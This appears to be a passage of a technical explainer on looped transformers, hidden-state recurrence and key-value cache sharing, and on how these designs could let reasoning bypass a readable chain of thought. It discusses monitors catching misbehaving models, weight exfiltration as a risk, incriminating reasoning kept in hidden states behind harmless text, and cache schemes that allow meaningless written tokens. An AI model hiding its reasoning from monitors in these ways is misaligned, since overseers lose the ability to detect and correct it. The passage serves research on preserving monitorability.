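# Looping within a token versus carrying hidden state between tokens: which language-model designs remove legible reasoning

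## How a transformer carries information from one token to the next

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes as one unit. Nearly all of the most capable models use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Many of these models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This raises their scores on hard problems. People or other programs can also read the chain of thought to look for signs that a model is cheating on a task or working against its users.

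Two kinds of change to the transformer could weaken that check. Some designs run the same layers several times before producing each token. Others pass internal vectors from one token to the next, alongside the written text or in place of it. Both are often called "latent reasoning", but they differ considerably in how much reasoning can happen without any of it appearing as text. The difference depends on which earlier computations can reach which later ones, so we start by tracing these paths in the ordinary transformer.

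### From text to vectors and back to text

A transformer cuts its input into tokens and looks each one up in a table that holds one vector, a list of numbers, for every entry in its vocabulary. From then on it keeps a separate vector for each position, meaning each token's place in the sequence, and sends that vector up through a stack of layers. The vector that a position has at a given layer is its hidden state. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, build the hidden state of position $i$ at layer $l$ as a sum:

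$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}) + \text{FFN}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

The first term is the position's state from the layer below. FFN, the feedforward block, transforms the position's own state after attention has added to it (the "mid" state). Only Attn, the attention block, brings in information from other positions. It multiplies the hidden states of the layer below by learned matrices to get a query for position $i$ and a key and a value for every position up to and including $i$. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the block gives that position's value. The block then adds up the weighted values, and the sum carries information from earlier positions to position $i$.

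Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so a new token never changes the keys and values of the tokens before it. The model computes these keys and values once and stores them for each layer in the key-value cache. For each new token, it computes only that token's hidden states, and each layer reads its own stored entries.

At the top of the stack, the model multiplies the last position's hidden state by another matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It draws one token according to those probabilities (this is called sampling), appends the token to the text, and looks up its vector at the bottom of the stack for the next round. One run from bottom to top, ending in a prediction, is called a forward pass.

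### What a hidden state can read

The hidden states form a grid, with positions across and layers up. Layer 0 holds the vectors straight from the lookup table. Take a model with four layers that is working on position 4 and has got as far as layer 3:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | out of reach | out of reach | out of reach | not yet computed |
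| Layer 3 | out of reach | out of reach | out of reach | **current state** |
| Layer 2 | direct | direct | direct | direct |
| Layer 1 | indirect | indirect | indirect | indirect |
| Layer 0 | indirect | indirect | indirect | indirect |

Attention at layer 3 reads the layer-2 states directly. It gets information from layers 0 and 1 indirectly, because the layer-2 states already draw on them. The model computed the layer-3 and layer-4 states of the earlier positions before it began position 4, but the current state cannot access them.

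Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, give the general rule. In a standard transformer, the set of earlier states within reach of layer $\ell$ at position $t$ is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{std}}(t,\ell) = \{(t',\ell') \mid \ell' < \ell \ \text{and}\ t' < t\}$$

A state can draw on every earlier position, but only at lower layers. For the state in the grid, that makes three positions times three layers, or nine states (the formula leaves out the state's own column). The set grows with $t$ times $\ell$, so a high layer late in a long text has many states to draw on. It cannot use anything that equally deep or deeper layers computed from the earlier tokens. Information moves right and up in the grid, never down, and every move to a later position uses up one layer. Information therefore travels at most $L$ steps within one forward pass of a model with $L$ layers, as *Ceiling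 of a Task* (2026) puts it in a theoretical study of what transformers can do without a chain of thought.

The cache preserves old computation for as long as the text goes on, but a result from layer $\ell$ is still readable only to layers above $\ell$. Wang and colleagues call such results "depth-frozen". The model cannot feed them back into the bottom layer when it processes later tokens. It does not cache the top layer's output at all, because no higher layer would read it.

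*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives an example of an error this constraint can cause. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash about a man who takes a day off work, gets out his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". The model gave footwear advice for a river bank, but when asked next whether the man would find an ATM at this bank, it said he very likely would. Mozer and colleagues attribute the error to the depth at which the model resolves the word's meaning. They draw on earlier experiments with another Google model, Gemma 2 9B, in which "bank" stayed ambiguous in the shallow layers and took on its river sense only deep in the network. The shallow layers of later tokens had no access to the resolved meaning, so they used the ambiguous one. Mozer and colleagues add that newer models make this mistake much less often, so the example is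 more useful for illustrating the constraint than for measuring how much it hurts a current system.

Engineers accept the restriction because it makes training fast. The whole text is available during training, and no state depends on an earlier token's state at the same or a deeper layer, so the hardware can compute all positions of a layer at once. When the model generates text, it has to go token by token anyway, so the restriction has no benefit at that stage, as Wang and colleagues point out. This gives designers a continuing incentive to remove it.

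### The way back down

Only the sampled token returns to the bottom of the stack. It can carry at most $\log_2 |V|$ bits, where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, or 15 bits for a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng et al., 2025) compares those 15 bits with a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each, which holds 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much. Both figures are upper limits on capacity, not estimates of how much useful information a model actually sends by either route, but the gap is wide enough to explain why designers keep trying to send the hidden state.

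Suppose a calculation has twelve steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a four-layer model can do one step per layer. The first pass computes steps 1 to 4, so the result of step 4 is in the top layer. If the model writes that result as a token, the token enters the bottom layer in the second pass, which computes steps 5 to 8. The model then writes the result of step 8, and the third pass computes steps 9 to 12. The calculation takes three passes, and the output text contains two intermediate results followed by the answer.

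If the model writes dots instead, layer 4 in the second column can read the result of step 3 from the first column and repeat step 4. It can't read the result of step 4, because that result is also produced at layer 4. The same limit applies to every later column. Dots add columns to the grid but no rows, so the calculation never gets past step 4.

The example assumes there is no shortcut, but often there is one. To find out whether a string of twelve binary digits contains an odd number of 1s, a person would probably keep track digit by digit, which takes twelve steps. A network can instead compare the digits in pairs, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on. Mozer and colleagues use this problem to show that the number of layers need only grow with the logarithm of the string's length. Twelve digits need four layers, so the toy model could process them in one pass. The number of steps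 a person would take is therefore a poor guide to the number a transformer needs, which depends on the longest chain of steps that no rearrangement can shorten.

Such chains probably exist for tasks people care about. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites results from complexity theory showing that, if certain widely believed conjectures hold, some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time have no shallow parallel solution. One such problem is a standard form of planning under uncertainty.

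### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer's chain of thought is the only route for information to flow from later layers to earlier ones. Any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning must therefore at some point pass through the text, which serves as working memory. The most severe risks, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company's servers unnoticed, probably require long planning. If so, a model planning such an act has to put part of the plan where a monitor can see it.

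*Ceiling of a Task* proves that when a chain of thought raises a model's accuracy above what it could reach without one, no shallow computation could have written that chain, even approximately. The chain's tokens have to build on one another over a number of steps that grows with the input. A shallow computation can then read the answer off the finished chain, so all the serial work is in the written tokens.

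But these results are about information, so they would hold equally well if a model reasoned in a private code instead of English. Korbak and colleagues concede this. They rely on models' strong tendency to use words in their usual sense, which comes from first learning language from human writing. They claim only that models do this by default, and they expect that heavier training on correct answers alone could erode the tendency.

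Text may be unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents the computation behind the answer, even when it is in plain English and the model cannot do without it. In the twelve-step example, the model has to write down two intermediate results, but it does not have to write down why it is doing the calculation. If that reason takes fewer than four steps to work out, the model can do so within a single pass and write only the arithmetic. Korbak and colleagues also allow that the incriminating part of the reasoning could stay in the hidden states while the visible part looks harmless.

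Models can solve easy tasks without writing any text, and some of these tasks are not trivial. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer relatively easy competition mathematics problems immediately, without written reasoning, and it got 45% right. The score rose to 51% when meaningless filler, such as a row of counted numbers, came before the answer. The dots in the worked example did not help, but here the filler's extra columns presumably gave the model room to do more work side by side, much as the pairs of digits do. In a standard transformer, the extra columns do not allow a longer chain of dependent steps. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models get better at working in their hidden states, and they leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

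Models also write out reasoning that they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity from necessity, where a model cannot do the reasoning without writing it out. They say nobody knows how much each contributed to the cases in which monitors have caught models misbehaving, including some where the models explicitly stated their intention. The distinction matters because a new architecture can remove the necessity at once. The propensity might last for a while, but further training can remove it.

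### Two directions of recurrence, and three questions

Designers can add hidden computation by extending the grid upward or sideways. Depth recurrence extends it upward by applying the same layers several times within the forward pass for one token, and a model that does this is called a looped transformer. If the toy model ran its four layers three times, it would have twelve rows and could finish the twelve-step calculation in one pass.

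Cross-position recurrence passes hidden state from one position to the next, where the model processes it further without first turning it into text. Attention also moves information to later positions, but each transfer uses up a layer. A recurrent link leads to the same layer or a lower one, so a hidden chain of computation can continue for as long as the model keeps producing tokens. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) proposes a model with recurrence both within positions (vertical) and across them (horizontal). It describes the vertical direction as setting how deeply the model can reason at each step, and the horizontal direction as determining whether that reasoning carries forward in hidden form or the model has to reconstruct it at each new position.

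The labels are less stable than they look. Coconut, a method that feeds the top hidden state back in as the next input in place of a word, counts as horizontal in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, while Mozer and colleagues list it as recurrent in both depth and step. Both have a point, since the vector goes from the top of the stack to the bottom and also moves one place to the right. It is safer to leave the labels aside and put the same questions to every design:

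1. Does the model still emit text as it works?
2. Can hidden computation continue past one token without becoming text?
3. Does the text still carry the reasoning?

An ordinary transformer emits text at every step. Its cache also carries hidden results from one token to the next, but only later layers can use a result computed at a given layer, so a chain of hidden computation soon reaches the last layer. A long calculation therefore has to pass its intermediate results through the text. The text usually contains much more than those results, though the calculation doesn't require it.

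Other designs are mixed cases. A model with latent feedback returns a deep hidden state to a shallower layer alongside the sampled token, so it writes ordinary text while hidden computation continues from token to token. This is clear from the architecture before training starts. Whether the text still carries the reasoning also depends on the training and the task, so researchers have to measure it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers two proxies that a capable language model can score from a prompt: legibility, or whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, or whether the text contains the reasoning that leads to the answer. High scores on tasks that a model could have done silently would mostly reflect its habits, and would be weak evidence about what it writes once it has another route for its harder thinking.

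## Looping the layers within a single token

Looping adds rows to the grid without adding weights. The Universal Transformer did this in 2018, and Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters (learned weights), does it on a larger scale. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained Huginn from scratch on 800 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific writing, as they describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). They wanted a model that could use more computation on a hard problem without writing more.

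### One token's route through Huginn

Huginn stores eight layers in three groups. Two layers form the prelude, four form the recurrent block and two form the coda. For an input text $x$ and a chosen number of loops $r$, the model computes

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The prelude $P$ turns the tokens into vectors $e$, one for each position. The initial state $s_0$ is random noise. In each loop, the model joins $e$ and the latest state end to end, uses a learned matrix to bring the result back to 5,280 numbers, and runs the four layers of the recurrent block $R$ on it. After the last loop, the coda $C$ converts the state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model then samples one token, as any transformer does, and moves on to the next position.

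Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, points out that the state can drift away from the input over many loops unless $e$ is fed in at every loop. Together with this repeated input, the random start pushes the model to settle on a state that depends on the text and not on where the loop began.

The number of layers the model runs for each token, its executed depth, is

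$$D = l_P + r\, l_R + l_C = 2 + 4r + 2$$

where each $l$ is the number of layers in a group. With 32 loops this comes to 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight.

During training, Geiping and colleagues drew a random loop count for each sequence, usually below the target average but occasionally far above it. To save memory, they computed updates to the recurrent block from only the last eight loops. Logan, an independent researcher, tested the effect of random loop counts by comparing two tiny models. The model always trained with four loops had a prediction error of 1.97 at four loops (lower is better), but 6.01 at one loop and 2.50 at sixteen. The model trained with random counts had an error of about 1.88 at four, eight and sixteen loops.

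A user can fix the number of loops in advance or have the model stop when further loops barely change its prediction. To do the latter, Geiping and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities after each loop with those from the loop before. They stopped once the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, fell below 0.0005. This rule needs no extra training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects, Huginn ran about 3.5 more loops on moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. Stopping early lowered its score on a conversation benchmark only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56.

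### A taller grid with the same connections

Suppose the four-layer toy model runs its layers three times for each token and keeps a separate key-value cache for each loop. The second run of layer 1 stores its own keys and values, and at later positions only the second run of layer 1 reads them. For the purpose of tracing paths, it is layer 5. The third run of layer 4 is layer 12. The rule for the ordinary transformer therefore still applies, with executed layers in place of stored ones: a state can draw on earlier positions, but only at lower rows. (This no longer holds if the loops share a single cache.)

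The same equivalence holds for memory use. In a September 2026 article, Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, discusses Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs 22 layers twice. Its cache takes up as much memory as that of an ordinary transformer with 44 different layers, so looping saves memory only on weights.

A looped model also emits a token at the end of every full pass, and later positions receive only that token and the caches. Raschka contrasts this with the recurrent neural network, an older design that carries a hidden state from one token to the next. Huginn normally starts each token from fresh noise rather than from the previous token's final state. Geiping and colleagues also tried a variant that reuses that state, which adds a link between positions, and some tokens then settled in fewer loops.

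More rows mean less of a long calculation has to appear as text. Take a calculation of 120 steps, where each step depends on the one before and takes one layer. The four-layer model needs 30 passes and has to write 29 intermediate results before the answer. With three loops, it needs 10 passes and writes nine. With thirty loops, it could do the whole calculation in one pass without writing any. A 240-step calculation would require it to write one halfway through. Looping raises the amount of reasoning the model can do between two tokens, but longer calculations still have to be partly written out.

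### Why more loops do not let a model keep track forever

Many tasks require a model to maintain a state, such as the position of the pieces in a chess game, and update it with each new input. Mozer and colleagues write this as $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state after input $x_t$. They argue that a looped transformer can do this only for a limited number of inputs, no matter how many loops it has.

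Let $d(t)$ be the executed layer at which the model has finished computing $s_t$. To compute $s_t$ at position $t$, the model needs $s_{t-1}$ from the previous position, and attention can fetch it only from a lower row. It follows that

$$d(t) \ge d(t-1) + 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d(t) \ge d(0) + t$$

Each update moves the state up at least one layer. In a model with 132 executed layers, the state can therefore go through at most about 130 updates before it reaches the top, and fewer if an update takes several layers. Increasing the loops from 32 to 64 roughly doubles this limit.

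Mozer and colleagues attribute the limit to parallel training, which looping preserves. All positions can go through the first loop together, then the second, and so on. A model that can track any state indefinitely has to give up this parallelism, because the computation at each position must wait for the finished result from the previous one. Looping is easy to add to existing training methods because it keeps the parallelism, but for the same reason it cannot remove the limit.

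The bound applies only when each update must be computed after the previous one. If a model can combine updates in pairs, as in the example of counting 1s, 132 layers are enough for any text anyone will ever write. Mozer and colleagues cite proofs that such solutions exist for several kinds of tracking problem, but add that these proofs don't guarantee that training will find them.

The loop count can also grow with the input. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examined a small model that ran one loop for each input token. The model kept its running result at the position where the answer comes out and applied one more operation in each loop. This design avoids a fixed limit on the number of loops, but each token takes more compute as the text gets longer. It also requires knowing how many loops a problem needs, which is easy for a puzzle of known length but hard for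 ordinary text.

### The steps a looped model takes in silence

Researchers have observed small looped models working through chains of dependent steps. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (*Loop, Think, & Generalize*, 2026) trained models on invented facts that link one entity to another, then asked questions that require several facts in a row. A real-world equivalent is "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", which takes two steps, or hops. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

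Ordinary transformers tend to look up the first fact in a two-hop question in the shallow layers and the second in the deeper ones, so they can't use a fact for the second hop if training has stored it only in the shallow layers. A looped model applies the same weights in every loop, so a fact it can look up in the first loop is also available in the second.

Kohli and colleagues tested this with 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities. They kept 5% of the facts out of all two-hop questions during training, so the model saw these facts only on their own. A four-layer model that ran once never learned to combine them. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as four layers run twice, also failed, however long it trained. The looped model learned to combine them after about 7,000 passes through the training data with two loops, and after about 2,000 with four.

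A looped transformer has the same paths through its grid as an ordinary transformer of the same depth, and the ordinary one could in principle learn identical weights in every repeated layer. In practice it doesn't, so looping can let a model do a step silently that the ordinary transformer would not have learned to do. The model could then stop writing out an intermediate result, here the name of the performer, that a monitor would otherwise have been able to read.

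For longer chains, Kohli and colleagues started with short questions and added a hop each time the model mastered the current length. A model with four layers and eight loops reached 16 hops, or one hop for every two executed layers. With six loops it reached 13 hops, nearly the same rate. The number of hops the models could handle grew roughly in proportion to their depth, as one would expect from Mozer and colleagues' argument when updates run in sequence. The models evidently did not find a solution with logarithmic depth.

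Liang and colleagues examined a model of the same general design, with three layers in each loop, and checked which entity the hidden state encoded at each position in the chain. The correct entity for the first hop appeared at the first relation in the question, the entity for the second hop at the second relation, and so on, with each loop extending this sequence by one or two positions. To test whether the model used these states, they replaced the one at the twelfth hop with a state from a run that had started with a different entity. In 56% of cases, the next position then produced the entity that follows from the replacement. These are toy models on an artificial task, but the state moves up through the grid much as in the schematic argument.

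### What Huginn gains from its loops

Geiping and colleagues tested the finished Huginn model at several loop counts. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on four multiple-choice benchmarks where guessing gives 25%.

| Loops | Executed layers | SciQ (science facts) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | ARC-Challenge (school science) | MMLU (many subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 80.0 | 43.5 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
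| 8 | 36 | 92.1 | 58.5 | 35.2 | 25.3 |
| 16 | 68 | 93.9 | 64.7 | 37.7 | 31.3 |
| 32 | 132 | 93.5 | 65.2 | 38.2 | 31.4 |

Most of the gain comes in the first sixteen loops. SciQ, which mainly requires recall, is close to its ceiling after eight.

Looping helps more on the school-level word problems in the GSM8K benchmark. Huginn solves essentially none of them with one loop, and 42% with 32 loops when the graders accept any answer format. Part of that gap is artificial because Huginn rarely trained with a single loop, so its one-loop score is weak evidence of what eight ordinary layers could learn. A better comparison is with the ordinary model that Geiping and colleagues trained on the same data with the same number of parameters. After 180 billion tokens of training, the ordinary model solved about 2% of the problems and the looped model solved 10%.

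But models with equal parameters can use different amounts of computation, and training Huginn took about as much arithmetic as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. Geiping and colleagues leave a controlled comparison at equal computation to future work, but their results include the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 after training on 800 billion tokens, the same number as Huginn. OLMo 2 scored 59.5% on MMLU and Huginn scored 31.4%. On a set of harder mathematics problems, Huginn scored 12.6% and OLMo 2 scored 5.7%. The comparison is rough because the training data differed, but it suggests that computation used for loops improves multi-step work more than it improves knowledge, which needs somewhere to be stored.

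Huginn's main GSM8K scores come from a test in which the model writes out its working before answering. Looping therefore improved the results of its written reasoning, and the scores are not evidence that Huginn can solve those problems without writing out its steps.

### Ouro: four loops and a written chain of thought

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained looped models nearly ten times as long, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The models, called Ouro, come from ByteDance and several universities. The smaller has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. Ouro has no separate prelude or coda. It runs the entire stack four times, so the smaller model executes 96 layers per token and the larger executes 192.

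A small extra component, the exit gate, decides when to stop. After loop $t$ it outputs a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there, given that the model has not stopped already. The probability of having stopped by loop $n$ is

$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{n} (1 - \lambda_j)$$

for any loop before the last, and the model uses the first loop at which this passes a threshold set by the user. Left to itself, such a gate learns to always choose the last loop. Later loops predict better, so they attract more of the training, which improves them further. Zhu and colleagues countered this with a term that rewards the gate for spreading its choices. They then froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to stop when another loop would bring almost no improvement. At an average of 2.5 loops, the model scored about 66% on MMLU, close to the 67% it reached with all four. As Raschka notes, however, the code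 released with the model runs every loop before choosing an output, so users of that code save no computation.

Zhu and colleagues compared Ouro with ordinary models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using the same test procedure for all of them:

| Benchmark | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (many subjects) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
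| GSM8K (word problems) | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |

Ouro performs about as well as models roughly three times its size, and it trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3. It does not save much computation per token, since four runs through 1.4 billion parameters take at least as much computation as one run through 4 billion. Ouro's training data also differed, with a large share of mathematics, code and worked solutions in the later stages, which may account for some of its lead on MATH500.

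Their controlled experiments separate the effect of looping from that of the data. In one, small models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions and answer directly. Every model executed twelve layers, so all did the same amount of computation. On expressions with up to 24 operations, a model with twelve different layers got 35% right, while one with three layers run four times got 92%. A model with six layers run twice did no better than the one with twelve different layers. In a separate test of memory for invented biographies, looping gave no benefit, and models stored about two bits of information per parameter with or without it. This fits the pattern in Huginn's scores, where looping helps a model combine the information it has stored without increasing how much it can store.

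Ouro still writes a chain of thought. Zhu and colleagues made "Thinking" versions of both models by training them further on about 8.3 million public examples, mostly mathematics and code, including long worked reasoning. Using written reasoning, the smaller Thinking model solved 72% of OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level science and mathematics problems, with four loops and 2% with one. As with Huginn, the one-loop figure understates what a model trained for one loop could do. Still, a model that had replaced its written reasoning with loops would not need training on thousands of tokens of working per problem. We can't tell from these scores whether the text leaves out more of the reasoning as the loops increase, because the tests graded only the final answers.

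### Tokens settle at different speeds

Executed depth counts every layer a model runs, even those that contribute little because they barely change the state. Logan measured how much each loop changed the predictions of a 57-million-parameter looped model, based on Huginn's design and trained with an average of eight loops. He compared the next-token probabilities after each loop with those from the previous loop, and counted a token's prediction as still changing if they differed by more than a small threshold.

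| Loop | Tokens still moving |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 96.3% |
| 6 | 72.7% |
| 7 | 33.0% |
| 8 | 10.0% |
| 16 | 0.1% |

By the sixteenth loop, nearly every token had reached a fixed point, a state that further loops don't change. Spaces settled soonest and words took longest. When Logan stopped looping each token once its output was stable, the model matched the quality of running eight loops on every token while using an average of 4.9. A small predictor he trained to guess when a token was finished saved nothing. Both results come from a single training run of a very small model, and his test code did not run any faster.

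Huginn's states settle less consistently. Geiping and colleagues measured how far each token's state was from its state after 128 loops, which they used as an approximate endpoint. Many tokens' states moved straight to a fixed point. In an unsafe question that the model went on to refuse, the state settled especially slowly on the key words, "really wronged". Other tokens' states never settled, such as that of the "3" in a word problem about a three-egg omelette, which fell into a regular orbit. Several researchers have since tried to decode such states.

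In Kohli and colleagues' multi-hop task, the rule that stops looping when the probabilities barely change often stopped too soon. The model's output was stable from one loop to the next while it was still spread over several possible answers. They got better results by also requiring the model to be confident. Logan's measurements give good grounds for thinking that most ordinary tokens use only part of the available depth, but in the middle of a hard calculation, a token's output could stabilize before the model has finished the work.

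### Running more loops than in training

A user can run a looped model for more loops than it was trained with by changing a number. Adding layers to an ordinary transformer requires new weights and usually more training. If extra loops kept adding useful reasoning, hidden computation in a released model would have no clear upper limit.

On average text, running more loops than the training average does not seem to help. The prediction error of Logan's model fell from 3.80 with one loop to 3.20 with eight, its training average, and stayed at 3.20 with 16 and 32. A smaller model with a training average of four stopped improving at four. Logan hypothesizes that the number of useful loops matches the average used in training. Huginn, with a training average of 32, is consistent with this, but three models are weak evidence, and results on easy text may not show gains on harder problems.

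Ouro gets worse. Its training never went beyond four loops after an early stage, and the following scores show what happens past that point:

| Loops | Ouro 1.4B base, MMLU | Ouro 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 69.2 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 39.3 |

The base model loses three points by the eighth loop, while the Thinking model loses almost half its score. The olympiad test requires a long written answer, so small errors in individual tokens have more chance to build up, although Zhu and colleagues do not test that explanation.

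Extra loops do help on the multi-hop questions. Kohli and colleagues trained several models on chains of up to 12 hops. The models struggled with longer chains when they ran as many loops as in training. With more loops, a model trained with six loops reached 14 hops, while one trained with eight and another trained with random counts up to eight both reached 19. Models trained with four loops or fewer did not improve, which suggests that a model must first learn a step it can repeat.

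Even then, the model's confidence in the correct answer rose to a peak and fell with further loops, which Kohli and colleagues call "overthinking". Training with random loop counts slowed the decline, and feeding the input in again at every loop did not prevent it.

Liang and colleagues offer an explanation for why long chains break down. In the model where the result moves along the chain, an intermediate entity was useful for the next hop only soon after the model computed it. After further loops, the entity could still be read from the state in 97% of cases, but in a form the next hop could no longer use, and the model's score on that hop had dropped from 0.65 to 0.04. The models also rarely recovered from a mistake. If each hop has the same chance $h$ of going wrong and no error is repaired, the chance of completing $K$ hops is $(1-h)^K$. At 2% per hop, a chain of 12 hops succeeds 78%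 of the time and a chain of 100 hops 13% of the time. Liang and colleagues found that the error rate rises along the chain, which makes long chains even harder.

### Loop counts in larger training runs

The models with the longest training runs use few loops. Ouro began training with eight loops, but training became unstable, with sudden jumps in the error. Zhu and colleagues suspect that repeated passes through the same weights amplify small disturbances. They cut the count to four and kept it there. Nanbeige4.2-3B uses two. According to Raschka's account of its technical report, a third loop brought small gains that did not justify slower and less stable training.

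Computation and memory also limit how many loops are practical. Each additional loop requires another full run through the repeated layers and adds another set of cached keys and values unless the loops share them. Huginn can run 32 loops partly because its recurrent block has only four layers. A model that looped 100 layers 32 times would execute 3,200 layers per token.

Variable depth also complicates reinforcement learning, the stage of training that most improves written reasoning. Zhu and colleagues tried rewarding models for correct final answers and saw no significant improvement over their existing Thinking models. Software for generating text quickly assumes that every token takes the same path through the layers, and early exits break that assumption. Training at a fixed four loops ran without trouble but did not help either. Zhu and colleagues suspect that models this small had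 little left to gain after so much training on worked examples.

How much a model can work out before it has to write depends on its number of layers multiplied by its number of loops, so a model with few loops is not necessarily shallow. Nanbeige executes 44 layers in total over two loops, fewer than the 48 that Ouro 2.6B executes in one loop. The product also matters for GPT-6 Astra, which press reports describe as looped without giving a loop count.

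That product can also change after a model's release. Mozer and colleagues list methods that add loops to an existing ordinary transformer through further training, and several that add them without any training and still improve its reasoning. Raschka reports that the Nanbeige team got better results by training with loops from the start. Such retrofits may not support long silent calculations, because in tests of Ouro and of the multi-hop models, performance eventually fell when the loops went well beyond what the weights had learned to handle.

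## Cache sharing that links the loops of different tokens

A fixed number of loops limits how much a model can work out before it has to write, but only if each loop keeps its own key-value cache. Separate caches take a lot of memory, so engineers look for ways to share them. Some sharing methods let an early loop at one token read what a late loop computed at the previous token. Hidden computation can then continue from token to token, even though the number of loops per token stays the same.

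### What separate caches cost

If each loop keeps its own cache, Huginn's 32 loops need 32 times as much cache memory for the looped layers as a single loop would. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) warns that many loops can make such models impractical on devices with little memory.

Large servers have the same problem. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache*, ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 552-billion-parameter model, with eight loops on four Nvidia GB200 chips. With a separate cache for each loop, the server could hold seven requests of 128,000 tokens at once. With one cache for all loops, it could hold 38, as many as without looping. The model had not been trained with loops, so this test measures only serving capacity, not output quality.

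Sharing a cache does not always save time, even when it saves memory. In *LSTM-Style Looped Transformers with Shared KV Caches* (2026), a small model with a shared cache needed 2.7 times less memory, but each generation step took 37 milliseconds instead of 21. The paper does not identify the cause of the slowdown.

### Which loops can read which

In the standard design, as *LoopKV* (2026) describes it, each loop reads only the cache entries that the same loop wrote for earlier tokens, so extra tokens do not lengthen the longest hidden path.

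Sharing a cache between loops can save memory without creating a link from late loops to early ones. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a design that stores the first loop's cache in full. Later loops read that cache and a short window of their own recent entries. Models trained this way scored higher than the looped models they were compared with, while using much smaller caches.

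Huginn's method does create that link. Geiping and colleagues give each token a fixed number of cache slots, $k$, and loop $i$ reads and writes slot $i \bmod k$. Suppose a model runs ten loops with five slots. Loops 1 to 5 fill the slots, then loop 6 overwrites loop 1's entry, loop 7 overwrites loop 2's, and so on. By the time the model writes the token, the slots hold loops 6 to 10. At the next token, loop 1 goes to its usual slot and finds the previous token's loop 6 there:

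$$\text{loop 6, token 1} \to \text{loop 1, token 2} \to \dots \to \text{loop 6, token 2} \to \text{loop 1, token 3} \to \dots$$

Between one crossing and the next, the result goes through five more loops of processing. The longest path runs through all ten loops at the first token, enters the second token at loop 5, and continues to loop 10 there. After $N$ generated tokens its length in loops is

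$$10 + 5(N-1)$$

With a shared cache, the computation path across 100 tokens is 505 loops long, compared with ten loops under separate caches. If each loop has four layers, the path is about 2,020 layers long instead of 40. The model still writes a token after every ten loops, but it passes the result forward through the cache, so the written tokens could be meaningless, such as a row of dots.

More generally, with $R$ loops and $k$ slots, where $k$ divides $R$, each token adds $R-k$ loops to the hidden path. Using fewer slots therefore saves memory but lengthens the path. Geiping and colleagues tested as few as four slots, which at 32 loops would add 28 loops per token. They wrote that letting early loops read later ones creates "a computation that is deeper than the current number of recurrence steps".

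This link exists only when the model generates text one token at a time. When the model processes a prompt, it runs loop 1 on all positions at once, before loop 6 has written anything to the cache. The model can use the prompt's late-loop cache entries when it generates later tokens, but the computation path does not get longer with each prompt token.

Early stopping can also leave a loop with no matching entry to read, as when one token stops after four loops and the next token reaches its seventh. Geiping and colleagues have that loop read the deepest entry available. If the model does this only where the matching entry is missing, late loops can read entries from earlier loops, but no information passes from a later loop to an earlier one. If every loop reads the deepest entry, loop 1 reads the entry from the previous token's final loop. Their description fits either version.

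The simplest policy keeps only the last loop's entries and lets all loops read them. Some designs store an average over the loops instead, which also gives loop 1 access to late results. For a model with ten loops and no early stopping, the policies compare as follows:

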